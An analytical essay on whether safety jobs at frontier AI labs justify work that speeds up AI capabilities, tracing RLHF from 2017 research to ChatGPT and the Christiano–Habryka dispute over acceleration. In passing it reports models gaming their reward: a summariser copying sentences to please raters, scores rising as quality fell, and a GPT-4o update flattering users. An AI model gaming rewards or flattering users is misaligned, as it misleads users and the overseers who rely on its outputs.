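# Whether a safety role excuses work that advances AI capabilities

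## What a safety role is, and what it would mean for a role to excuse

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They employ people in safety roles, which are jobs whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of AI. Some of these employees' work also improves what AI systems can do (their capabilities) or makes the company's products easier to sell, and critics who fear powerful AI regard that as a harm. Whether an employee can answer these critics by citing the purpose of her job is a question in applied ethics, but it depends partly on disputed facts about how AI progress happens.

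Suppose an alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend, develops a training technique that makes her company's models follow instructions more closely and invent fewer facts. The models become both safer and a better product. Customers switch to them, the company puts the new revenue into a larger model, and a competitor copies the technique within the year. A critic accuses her of acceleration, because she has helped bring forward the date at which more powerful AI systems exist and left everyone less time to prepare for them, and she replies that safety is her job.

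The researcher is invented, but Anthropic has advertised this kind of job. In *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, the company seeks someone to train honesty, character and harmlessness into its language models and to help put the improvements "into production models", the ones that customers use. The rest of the story has a precedent too. Researchers with safety aims did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

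### What safety staff produce

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, lists several kinds of role meant to reduce catastrophic risk: technical safety research, governance research and advocacy, the design of company safety policies, and information security, which includes preventing the theft of trained models. These categories describe departments, but to judge whether a role speeds up AI capabilities, it matters more what the employee produces and whether that work becomes part of the model.

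A safety role often includes work that advances capabilities. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* trains agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, to have fewer severe accidents "while preserving their ability to act effectively and autonomously", and works closely with the capabilities team. Google DeepMind wants its *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* to "advance GDM's latest user-facing models". The team goal in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* posting is "safer, more capable base models", so there, at least, the employer has made improving capabilities part of the job.

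Honesty is a harder case. Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty* role involves reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that researchers can make a model more truthful simply by making it more accurate, which improves its general capabilities. They call such an improvement a capabilities externality when it is a by-product of safety work. They advise researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and on honesty in the narrow sense.

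Other staff produce knowledge about models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes the mandate as identifying and measuring future risks well before they can do harm, partly by demonstrating how badly a system could go wrong. Anthropic's *Research* briefly describes an Interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, and a Frontier Red Team, which examines what new models mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they see their team's role mainly as producing evidence that settles factual disagreements and techniques that improve execution. Their examples include an early suite of tests for dangerous capabilities. They also expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort applying its research in practice, so the line between studying a model and changing it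 moves over time.

Other safety staff mostly produce documents and decisions. The employee described in OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* works out how someone might use a model for a biological or cyber attack, or how people might lose control of the model, forecasts the risk, and helps turn the result into safeguards. Google DeepMind told applicants in February 2025 that its safety team develops and implements the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A threat model does not make an AI system more capable, but it can still speed up deployment. One of the eleven specialists who contributed to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* notes that even a pure gain in safety can encourage a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have judged too risky.

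### How a model gets made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (Formally, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token.) A function that has captured some chemistry predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't, so with enough text and computing power the weights come to encode a good deal of chemistry, even though nobody enters grammar or facts by hand.

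Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant because it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Engineers then use post-training to make the model usable. They typically train it on example conversations with good answers, then have it generate its own answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF, the scores come, directly or indirectly, from people's preferences between answers.

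The researcher in the example works in post-training, which gives her a partial defence on the facts. One of the anonymous specialists in 80,000 Hours' collection argues that aligning a language model makes it more useful without noticeably improving the base model's understanding of the world, which the specialist sees as the source of the danger. 80,000 Hours took a similar view in August 2024. It judged that larger models contribute most to acceleration and that work after pretraining contributes less, although such work improves products, which attract investment, which pays for larger models. Companies have since made large gains in reasoning through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so "it was only post-training" is now a weaker defence. How much weaker depends on the technique. Hers mostly changes manner and reliability, so it is closer to harmless than a method that teaches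 a model to solve new problems, but this defence doesn't cover the effects of the money her work brings in.

### Three readings of "safety is my job"

Suppose the critic is right about the effects. The researcher could then offer a justification, a reason that makes an otherwise wrong act right in the circumstances. Someone who smashes a car window to free a child from the heat has a justification, and nobody should wish that she had walked past. If the researcher means that the safety her work added outweighs the time it took away, she is offering a justification of this type. But it depends on the safety gained, not on her job, so a hobbyist who published the same technique could offer it too.

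Role morality is the view that holding a social or professional role changes what a person is morally required or permitted to do. The standard example is the defence lawyer, who may work to acquit a client she believes guilty, while a private citizen who tried as hard to keep a guilty man out of prison would look like an accessory. To justify work that advances AI capabilities, a safety role would need comparable authority, giving a researcher a permission that a hobbyist doing the same work lacks. That authority is awkward to claim when the company that defines the role also profits from those advances.

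An excuse, by contrast, leaves the act wrong but reduces or removes the blame, as when a man takes a stranger's coat because it looks like his own. Excuses mostly come down to ignorance, accident or compulsion. A safety role supplies none of these, and if anything it takes them away. Farquhar and Shah want recruits who accept that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might come soon and might threaten humanity's existence. A person hired for understanding the danger can't easily plead that she didn't know about it. Compulsion is no more plausible, since Anthropic offers $315,000 to $340,000 a year for the finetuning post, and people who can get such jobs can usually get others. Ignorance is a little more plausible on OpenAI's Agent Safety team, which welcomes applicants with no background in safety, and anyone may fail to foresee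 that her own technique, out of dozens, will be the one that sells. But then her failure to foresee this excuses her, and a salesman could have the same excuse.

The more modest reading treats her job as evidence about why she acts and what her work is likely to do. This claim has some force. 80,000 Hours thinks that roles aimed at catastrophic risk are less likely than most jobs at these companies to speed up progress, so a stranger who knows only her job title should expect less acceleration from her than from an engineer hired to scale up models. But once the critic knows what the technique did and who adopted it, the title adds almost nothing about effects. It is still some evidence of her motive, though weaker because the job also brings pay and prestige. One of the specialists in 80,000 Hours' collection warns job-seekers against "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment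 relevance". In the terms used here, such excuses are bad evidence, and often attempts at justification too.

In an actual argument, the readings are easy to confuse. If a critic grants that the researcher means well, either side can easily mistake that concession about motive for agreement that the work was right.

### Whether acceleration is a harm

The charge rests on a premise of its own. If bringing powerful AI forward does no harm, the researcher has nothing to justify.

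The argument for the premise is that powerful AI systems would carry grave risks, perhaps to human survival, and that reducing those risks through research and better institutions takes time, so anyone who brings the systems forward leaves less time for that work. An anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours' collection illustrates this with a hypothetical alignment problem that takes twenty years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one, in a world that will last five years after somebody builds AGI. Those five years are enough to solve half of the problem, so the other half needs ten years of work before AGI is built. If the steps have to be done in sequence, hiring more people later can't make up for the lost years.

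Several groups hold this view now. Axios reported in July 2026 (*First look*) that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 but doesn't think people can prevent it altogether. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and calls for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Employees inside the companies raised the question of pacing in a 2026 letter.

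In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that delaying superintelligence also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many of disease and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when x is below about 97%. More generally, the condition is x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are weights for the quality of life.

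The 97% comes almost entirely from the medical assumption. If the gain is 20 years of life, a case Bostrom also considers, and quality of life is unchanged, the formula gives a threshold of one in three. He counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work, though he notes that very long delays can be best once future generations are included. In his fuller model, safety research goes fastest just after the first AGI-capable system exists, because researchers can then examine the actual system. So in many scenarios the best course is to get there quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A safety researcher who speeds up progress toward that system is therefore relying on somebody else to pause once it exists. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper as an argument for accelerationism,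 which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Another objection is that delay could make later progress more abrupt. Chips keep improving and accumulating even if research on models slows, which creates a "hardware overhang". Whoever resumes the research can then train a much larger model at once, skipping the intermediate systems on which people would have tested their safety methods and got used to AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could happen, and Bostrom lists it as one way a pause could backfire. OpenAI has defended early commercial deployment on related grounds, though 80,000 Hours thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened that defence by pursuing large ventures in computing hardware.

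The researcher faces the same difficulty. Her technique raises revenue, which AI companies spend on chips, so her success may add to the stock of hardware that was supposed to be the problem. The specialist in 80,000 Hours' collection who defended post-training answers with the idea of a "spending overhang", that heavy spending now leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending around the arrival of AGI and gives people longer with systems that are close to AGI. The specialist also admits that such spending probably advances capabilities, and that much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models. The overhang is a decent reason to doubt that every month of delay is worth a month of safety work, but it is weak support for any particular speed-up.

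The argument closest to the companies' own outlook is that a careful company should lead. If somebody is going to build AGI, it is better built by people who test for danger and would hold back if they found it, so helping them move faster can lower the total risk even though it leaves less time before AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours accepts this argument if there is a particularly responsible company. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that a large, lasting lead over the whole field is "highly dubious", and that even with one, more money for safety research might reduce risk better than racing. Farquhar and Shah made a related claim in 2026, that Google's reputation for seriousness gives its safety decisions more weight with policymakers than another company's would have. That is a reason to want careful people inside Google, but it doesn't require Google to move faster. A technique also supports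 a company's lead only while rivals lack it, and the researcher's competitor had copied hers within a year.

Several of the specialists in 80,000 Hours' collection who are least worried about capabilities work still accept a version of the premise. One thinks the community worries too much about speeding up capabilities, but still considers speeding them up bad, other things equal. Another thinks the simple argument is right on average but too crude to guide a decision. They disagree with the critics mainly about how much one employee adds to an effort on which companies already spend billions, and what good she does in return.

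## How RLHF went from safety research to ChatGPT

RLHF is the standard example of safety work that sped up AI, and its history is unusually well documented. The researchers who developed it at OpenAI published each stage, and the engineer who led the work on ChatGPT has described how his team built it. In 2023 the method's best-known developer defended his role against a critic who had quantified the damage.

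### How the method works

RLHF usually begins with demonstrations, the example answers used at the start of post-training. If a user asks why her cactus is turning yellow, a contractor might write that she is probably watering it too much and should let the soil dry out. Other contractors answer thousands of other questions, and the model is trained on all these answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This training doesn't address the model's own mistakes, because nobody has yet looked at what the model writes.

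Engineers fill that gap by asking people to compare answers. For example, the model answers the cactus question twice. Answer A blames overwatering, answer B confidently recommends weekly fertiliser, and a rater picks A. Engineers ask for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because people give inconsistent marks.

No team of raters could judge the millions of answers that the last stage needs, so engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a question and an answer and outputs a score, r. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

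P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. Suppose the reward model at first gives A 0.2 and B 1.2, perhaps because raters have liked confident answers elsewhere. It then gives the rater's actual choice, A, a probability P of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Engineers adjust the reward model to lower −log P, which is 1.31 here and would be 0.31 if the scores were swapped. This raises A's score and lowers B's.

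In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model supplies the scores. Without a restraint the language model drifts towards strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty, and training raises

R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where π is the probability the model now gives to the answer, ρ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1.2 and has become 20 times likelier keeps a reward of 0.9. A gushing, repetitive answer that scores 1.5 and has become a million times likelier keeps only about 0.1.

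The reward model learns what raters approve of, which isn't always what is true. If the rater had known nothing about cacti and picked B, training would have made confident bad advice more common.

### From simulated robots to an assistant

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and colleagues, applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The system learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, which covered less than 1% of what it did. In about an hour, contractors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is hard to see how a programmer would write a reward for that.

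"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gave two reasons for the work. The first was a concern, credited to Bostrom and others, that an AI system will pursue the objective its designers wrote down when they wanted something else. The second was that programmers can't write down an objective for most real tasks, so solving that problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Readers in 2017 could therefore have learned from RLHF's inventors that it would make AI more useful.

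Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) next applied RLHF to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. They called learning rewards for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks", and pointed out that an AI system needs language to explain itself to the person supervising it. Raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage. After only 5,000 such choices, people preferred the new model's style to the original's 86% of the time.

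Summaries went less well. Trained on 60,000 of the raters' choices, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip the preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to ones people had written, but liked them no better than the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a shortcut. The raters' choices were also noisy, matching the researchers' 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

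In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their raters more closely. They said long-term worries about misaligned AI were part of their motive. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. When they optimized too strongly against the reward model, its scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell.

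*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gave evidence that human feedback could substitute for model size. The stated problem was that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had learned to predict web text, while users wanted a model that followed instructions helpfully and safely. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's paying customers. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. When asked to work from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

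The two added stages took little computing compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the computing done in a day by a machine running at a million billion operations per second. The supervised stage took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. The researchers concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at that moment, spending money on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than spending it on larger ones. Safety researchers could welcome this because it means that safety needn't be expensive, but it also makes alignment the cheapest improvement available to a product manager.

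A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company had been founded by former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers. Bai, Jones and colleagues tested whether RLHF carries an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in exchange for good behaviour. They trained models of many sizes, from 13 million weights to 52 billion, on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies. The small models did lose ability. The models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better than before on ordinary language benchmarks when the prompt held no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did. At the larger sizes, then, the safety training improved capabilities as a side effect, and companies were about to start selling models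 of those larger sizes.

### Who built ChatGPT

Christiano's team didn't build ChatGPT. He recounts the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 to apply human feedback to language models, then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over and developed the summarising work until it looked ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to products, and under Ryan Lowe this effort became a separate team, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out.

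John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the rest to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024. His team had built a system that answered questions by browsing the web, and it was clear to them that the next version should hold a conversation, since people ask follow-up questions. They built the chatbot on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of the year. They played down the browsing because the model already knew so much, and they gave the chatbot to friends and family. GPT-4 finished training in August. Its first instruction-following versions impressed everyone, and for a while people at OpenAI forgot about chat.

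Schulman's team went back to chat and mixed the chat data with the instruction data. They found chat easier to teach because raters had a clear idea of how a helpful robot should talk, but weren't sure what to look for when judging whether a model had completed a text helpfully. The chat models were also better at recognising their own limits, so they made up less. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with RLHF.

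By January ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users and was the fastest-growing consumer application on record, according to a UBS estimate reported by Reuters. Google's management had declared a "code red" in December. In January Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, although the two companies had been in talks since before ChatGPT's release. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine the next day.

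An essay in the technology magazine Reboot concludes that alignment research of this kind has ended up solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". The criticism is fair to what happened in 2022, but it leaves open how much of the commercial success was due to RLHF and how much sooner RLHF arrived because of safety researchers.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT was released. He justified the work by its results, not by his role. He wrote that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that research in this area needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

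He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions and train it on those judgements. He expected this simple version to run into trouble with powerful systems, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought the whole approach was too expensive to pursue, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. A working basic version would give them something to study and supply parts for more ambitious schemes, such as "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

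He gave several reasons to think that developing RLHF had done little harm. It mattered little to the companies' revenue at the time, since supervised training on good examples worked nearly as well. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, so their accidental contribution is probably a small part of the total. Holding RLHF back would also have left an overhang, because people would have underrated language models for longer and then caught up in a rush. He thought it would be much better if the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion.

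He also compared withholding RLHF to lobbying against a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. This is a good reply to anyone who simply wants AI to be unpleasant to use, but a weaker one to a critic who wants more time, since a few years of unpleasant AI might be worth accepting if advanced AI then arrived later and people were better prepared for it.

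By October 2023 Christiano had conceded part of this. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel asked him about the billions in investment that followed ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that the acceleration from ChatGPT's publicity was bad on balance, but much less bad than a general speed-up of AI, because governments had started to prepare. He estimated that if everyone slowed down by a year now, faster progress later would cancel half of that delay, perhaps two-thirds. He still thought alignment work as a whole did much more good than harm, because it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped AI up by as much as a year.

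He also argued that if faster progress is bad only because it leaves less time for alignment research, then skipping alignment research to gain time is self-defeating. That holds if alignment research is a single activity that one either does or doesn't do. But a researcher choosing between a project companies will pay for and one they won't can choose the second, and so gain time while still doing alignment research.

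### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the 2023 post appeared, challenged it in the comments. He was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to revenue just after ChatGPT's release. He guessed that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

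Christiano pressed Habryka for the total investment that the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was part of. Habryka guessed that all investment in AI in 2023 would come to between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, would depend on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which he thought was about right for the most successful AI product so far. After reading that ChatGPT had 100 million users, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%, as he reported in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

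Another commenter thought the totals were too high. He estimated that for four large companies to invest $50 billion each in a year, each would need to put about 55,000 more people on AI, though each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. He suggested $50 billion for the four together. If that replaces Habryka's figure for the large companies, the total falls to $150 billion and the swing that products could explain falls to about $38 billion. ChatGPT would then have to explain over a quarter of that swing, which makes $10 billion harder to believe. But $10 billion would also be a bigger share of all investment, nearly 7%, and so a larger acceleration if the figure were right.

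Christiano had at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he thought it meant money going to OpenAI, and partly because applying Habryka's method to every important event in AI seemed to give a sum far larger than the total. He then corrected himself in Habryka's favour, because the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically departs from its expected level by $100 billion, there could be a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each, since 100 × 10² = 100².

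Once he saw how broadly Habryka had defined investment, Christiano was probably happy to accept that it had risen by 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Two to five percent of a year is about one to two and a half weeks, and extra money rarely speeds up progress in full proportion. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

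Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that each dollar ChatGPT attracted did three to five times as much to bring AGI closer as an average dollar in AI, because more of it went straight into the pursuit of AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that figure gives three to ten weeks. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than one would guess from the money. He called the multiplier very uncertain, though most of his estimate depends on it. He was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks, and he thought that regulation would be much harder with Microsoft and Google both committed.

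These estimates are for ChatGPT, but the charge against a safety researcher concerns RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his figures RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. In a footnote he added to the post much later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures agree, since a few tenths of a percent of four years is three to six days. He put himself among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten, and wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant.

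### Would supervised training have done as well?

The estimates of a few days and several weeks differ mostly because of what they assume would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT did well because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, agreed that the excitement was about a free and convenient chat window. Matthew Barnett replied that he had run small Turing tests on an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and that ChatGPT had seemed better at dialogue from its first day.

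text-davinci-002 was central to the argument because OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest gain from one to the other. A commenter who had used the models most days for a year found the step from the base model to 002 much larger than the step from 002 to 003. But as a test of RLHF the comparison is flawed. The supervised training of 002 used answers that human reviewers had rated highest, so it already had human feedback in it, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

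Schulman's later account falls between the two positions. Asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, he told Patel that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close". One round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, though. People would have had to edit the model's own output over several rounds, which he said looks "a bit more like RL". Christiano was therefore probably right that reinforcement learning itself was dispensable, but Habryka was right that the alternative took more work than imitating good conversations. The repeated human correction of a model's own answers did matter, and the safety team had spent years learning to do it.

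Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon found that it could become hostile, argue with them and call itself Sydney. Within ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five turns. Habryka took up a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Other commenters objected that Microsoft might simply have trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not, and it could search the web, which gave users new ways to provoke it. Habryka granted that poor data was a plausible explanation and offered a bet. Because Gwern's account was a guess, the episode supports a narrower claim, made by one commenter, that human feedback may do little to improve a model's good answers and a lot to prevent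 terrible ones. Habryka's argument needs this claim, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a good deal about terrible answers.

### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano always thought that RLHF would be "done sooner or later". He thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, would have built ChatGPT or something as good anyway. Schulman's record is consistent with that. He had led the development of the algorithm that Ziegler's team used for the reinforcement learning stage, and he told Patel that GPT-3 changed his plans. Habryka answered that Schulman also had safety motives and might have avoided working on RLHF if people had warned him that the lack of it was holding back sales. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but that is weak evidence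 of what he would have done in 2022.

Habryka's better evidence was that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up RLHF, and he discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He thought other labs had had a year and a half to do so between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but they had nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. DeepMind is a partial exception, since in September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But Irving, who had led OpenAI's language work, was a senior author, so Sparrow too came out of the same small group.

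The related work cited in the papers themselves supports Christiano, though nobody in the exchange mentioned it. Ziegler and colleagues cite Böhm and colleagues, who in the same year trained a reward model on human evaluations of summaries and then optimised for it with reinforcement learning. They also cite researchers who had learned rewards from people to improve dialogue systems. The 2017 paper credits earlier work on learning from human rankings. So the idea was available to people with no connection to OpenAI's safety team. None of those outside groups had tried it at the scale of GPT-3 before 2022, so safety researchers probably brought RLHF forward by some months or a few years, though they probably weren't the only people who could have invented it.

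Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have built it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect anything has in science and engineering. The reply is correct, but it applies to the harms of his work as well as the benefits. If having RLHF two years early counts as a benefit to alignment research, then having it in a product two years early counts as a harm.

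### What people expected before ChatGPT

Habryka wrote that for two years before ChatGPT he had argued that RLHF addressed exactly what was holding back commercial use, and that this was the main point of dispute in those conversations. As he remembered it, Christiano made an efficiency argument: if RLHF were so valuable, people who cared about capabilities would already be working on it, and they weren't. Habryka said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that his position "was and is" that RLHF was certain to come, that having it early was valuable, and that his team did it before it mattered commercially. He didn't directly address the efficiency argument.

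That argument was weak at the time, and the InstructGPT paper undermined it in March 2022 by reporting that investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A few months later, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned of capabilities externalities. The scale of ChatGPT's success was harder to foresee. OpenAI's staff lost interest in chat for part of 2022, and Habryka raised his estimate because he hadn't expected so much growth. A researcher in 2019 could foresee that RLHF would make models more useful, but it would be harsh to blame her for not foreseeing how fast ChatGPT would grow.

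Christiano thought the most compelling objection to the RLHF work was that most of the follow-up research it was meant to enable didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size and only seemed to start working on later ones. He had expected experiments with debate and similar methods to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by about a factor of a hundred. He could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited small models. He also thought that if safety researchers had done harm, they did more of it by helping to train language models than by inventing RLHF.

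### RLHF since 2023

Companies still use RLHF to shape how models behave, but it no longer looks like much of a safeguard by itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ziegler's team had found the same weakness in 2019, when their model learned to please raters who were checking for copied sentences. Christiano had never claimed that RLHF would be much of a safeguard by itself. He argued for it because people would learn from watching it fail.

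Training after pretraining has become a more important source of capability. In May 2024 Schulman agreed that most of GPT-4's improvement since its release had come from post-training. The gain was about 100 points on a chess-style rating scale, enough for users to prefer the newer version's answer roughly 64% of the time. He expected companies to put more computing power into post-training, and they have. The reinforcement learning behind the later gains in reasoning rewards a model for a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. It doesn't use human raters, but it does use the last stage of RLHF, and Irving's and Christiano's teams were among the first to build the software for running that stage on large language models.

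Whether this should raise the estimates depends on how soon others would have built the same thing, which is no clearer now than it was in 2023. Nobody seems to have redone the calculation with later investment figures. The only revision that concerns RLHF itself is Christiano's footnote. Its "few days" covers his own work up to 2020, not the whole safety team's, so it can't be compared directly with Habryka's estimate of weeks.

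## Other ways safety work speeds up capabilities, and how the effect is measured

RLHF sped up AI because it helped make a product that people wanted. Safety research can also give capabilities researchers a technique or an insight, automate their work, or make a company look trustworthy to recruits and investors. The evidence that it has done so is much stronger in some cases than in others. Some researchers have tried to measure how much safety progress and capabilities progress overlap.

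### Process supervision and reasoning models

A language model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by bad reasoning, for instance through two mistakes that cancel out. Under outcome supervision, the reward model learns only from final answers, so it will score that solution highly. Under process supervision, people mark every step of a solution and the reward model learns to judge the steps.

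*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared process supervision with outcome supervision at OpenAI, using GPT-4. Leike and Schulman were co-authors. Part of the argument for process supervision was that it is safer, because people can follow a model's reasoning more easily if training has rewarded steps that people endorse, and a model that learns only from outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. Labellers marked the steps of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, generally stopping at the first error. OpenAI released about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions as a dataset, PRM800K. To get the most from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

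The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each step being correct. A solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4 scores about 0.38, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. On more than 200 questions from recent school exams and maths contests, with 100 solutions to choose from, the success rate was 72.9% with process supervision, 63.8% with outcome supervision and 61.3% with a majority vote.

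Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that this safety method also makes models more capable. They hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. The same gain is called a capabilities externality when it is counted as a harm.

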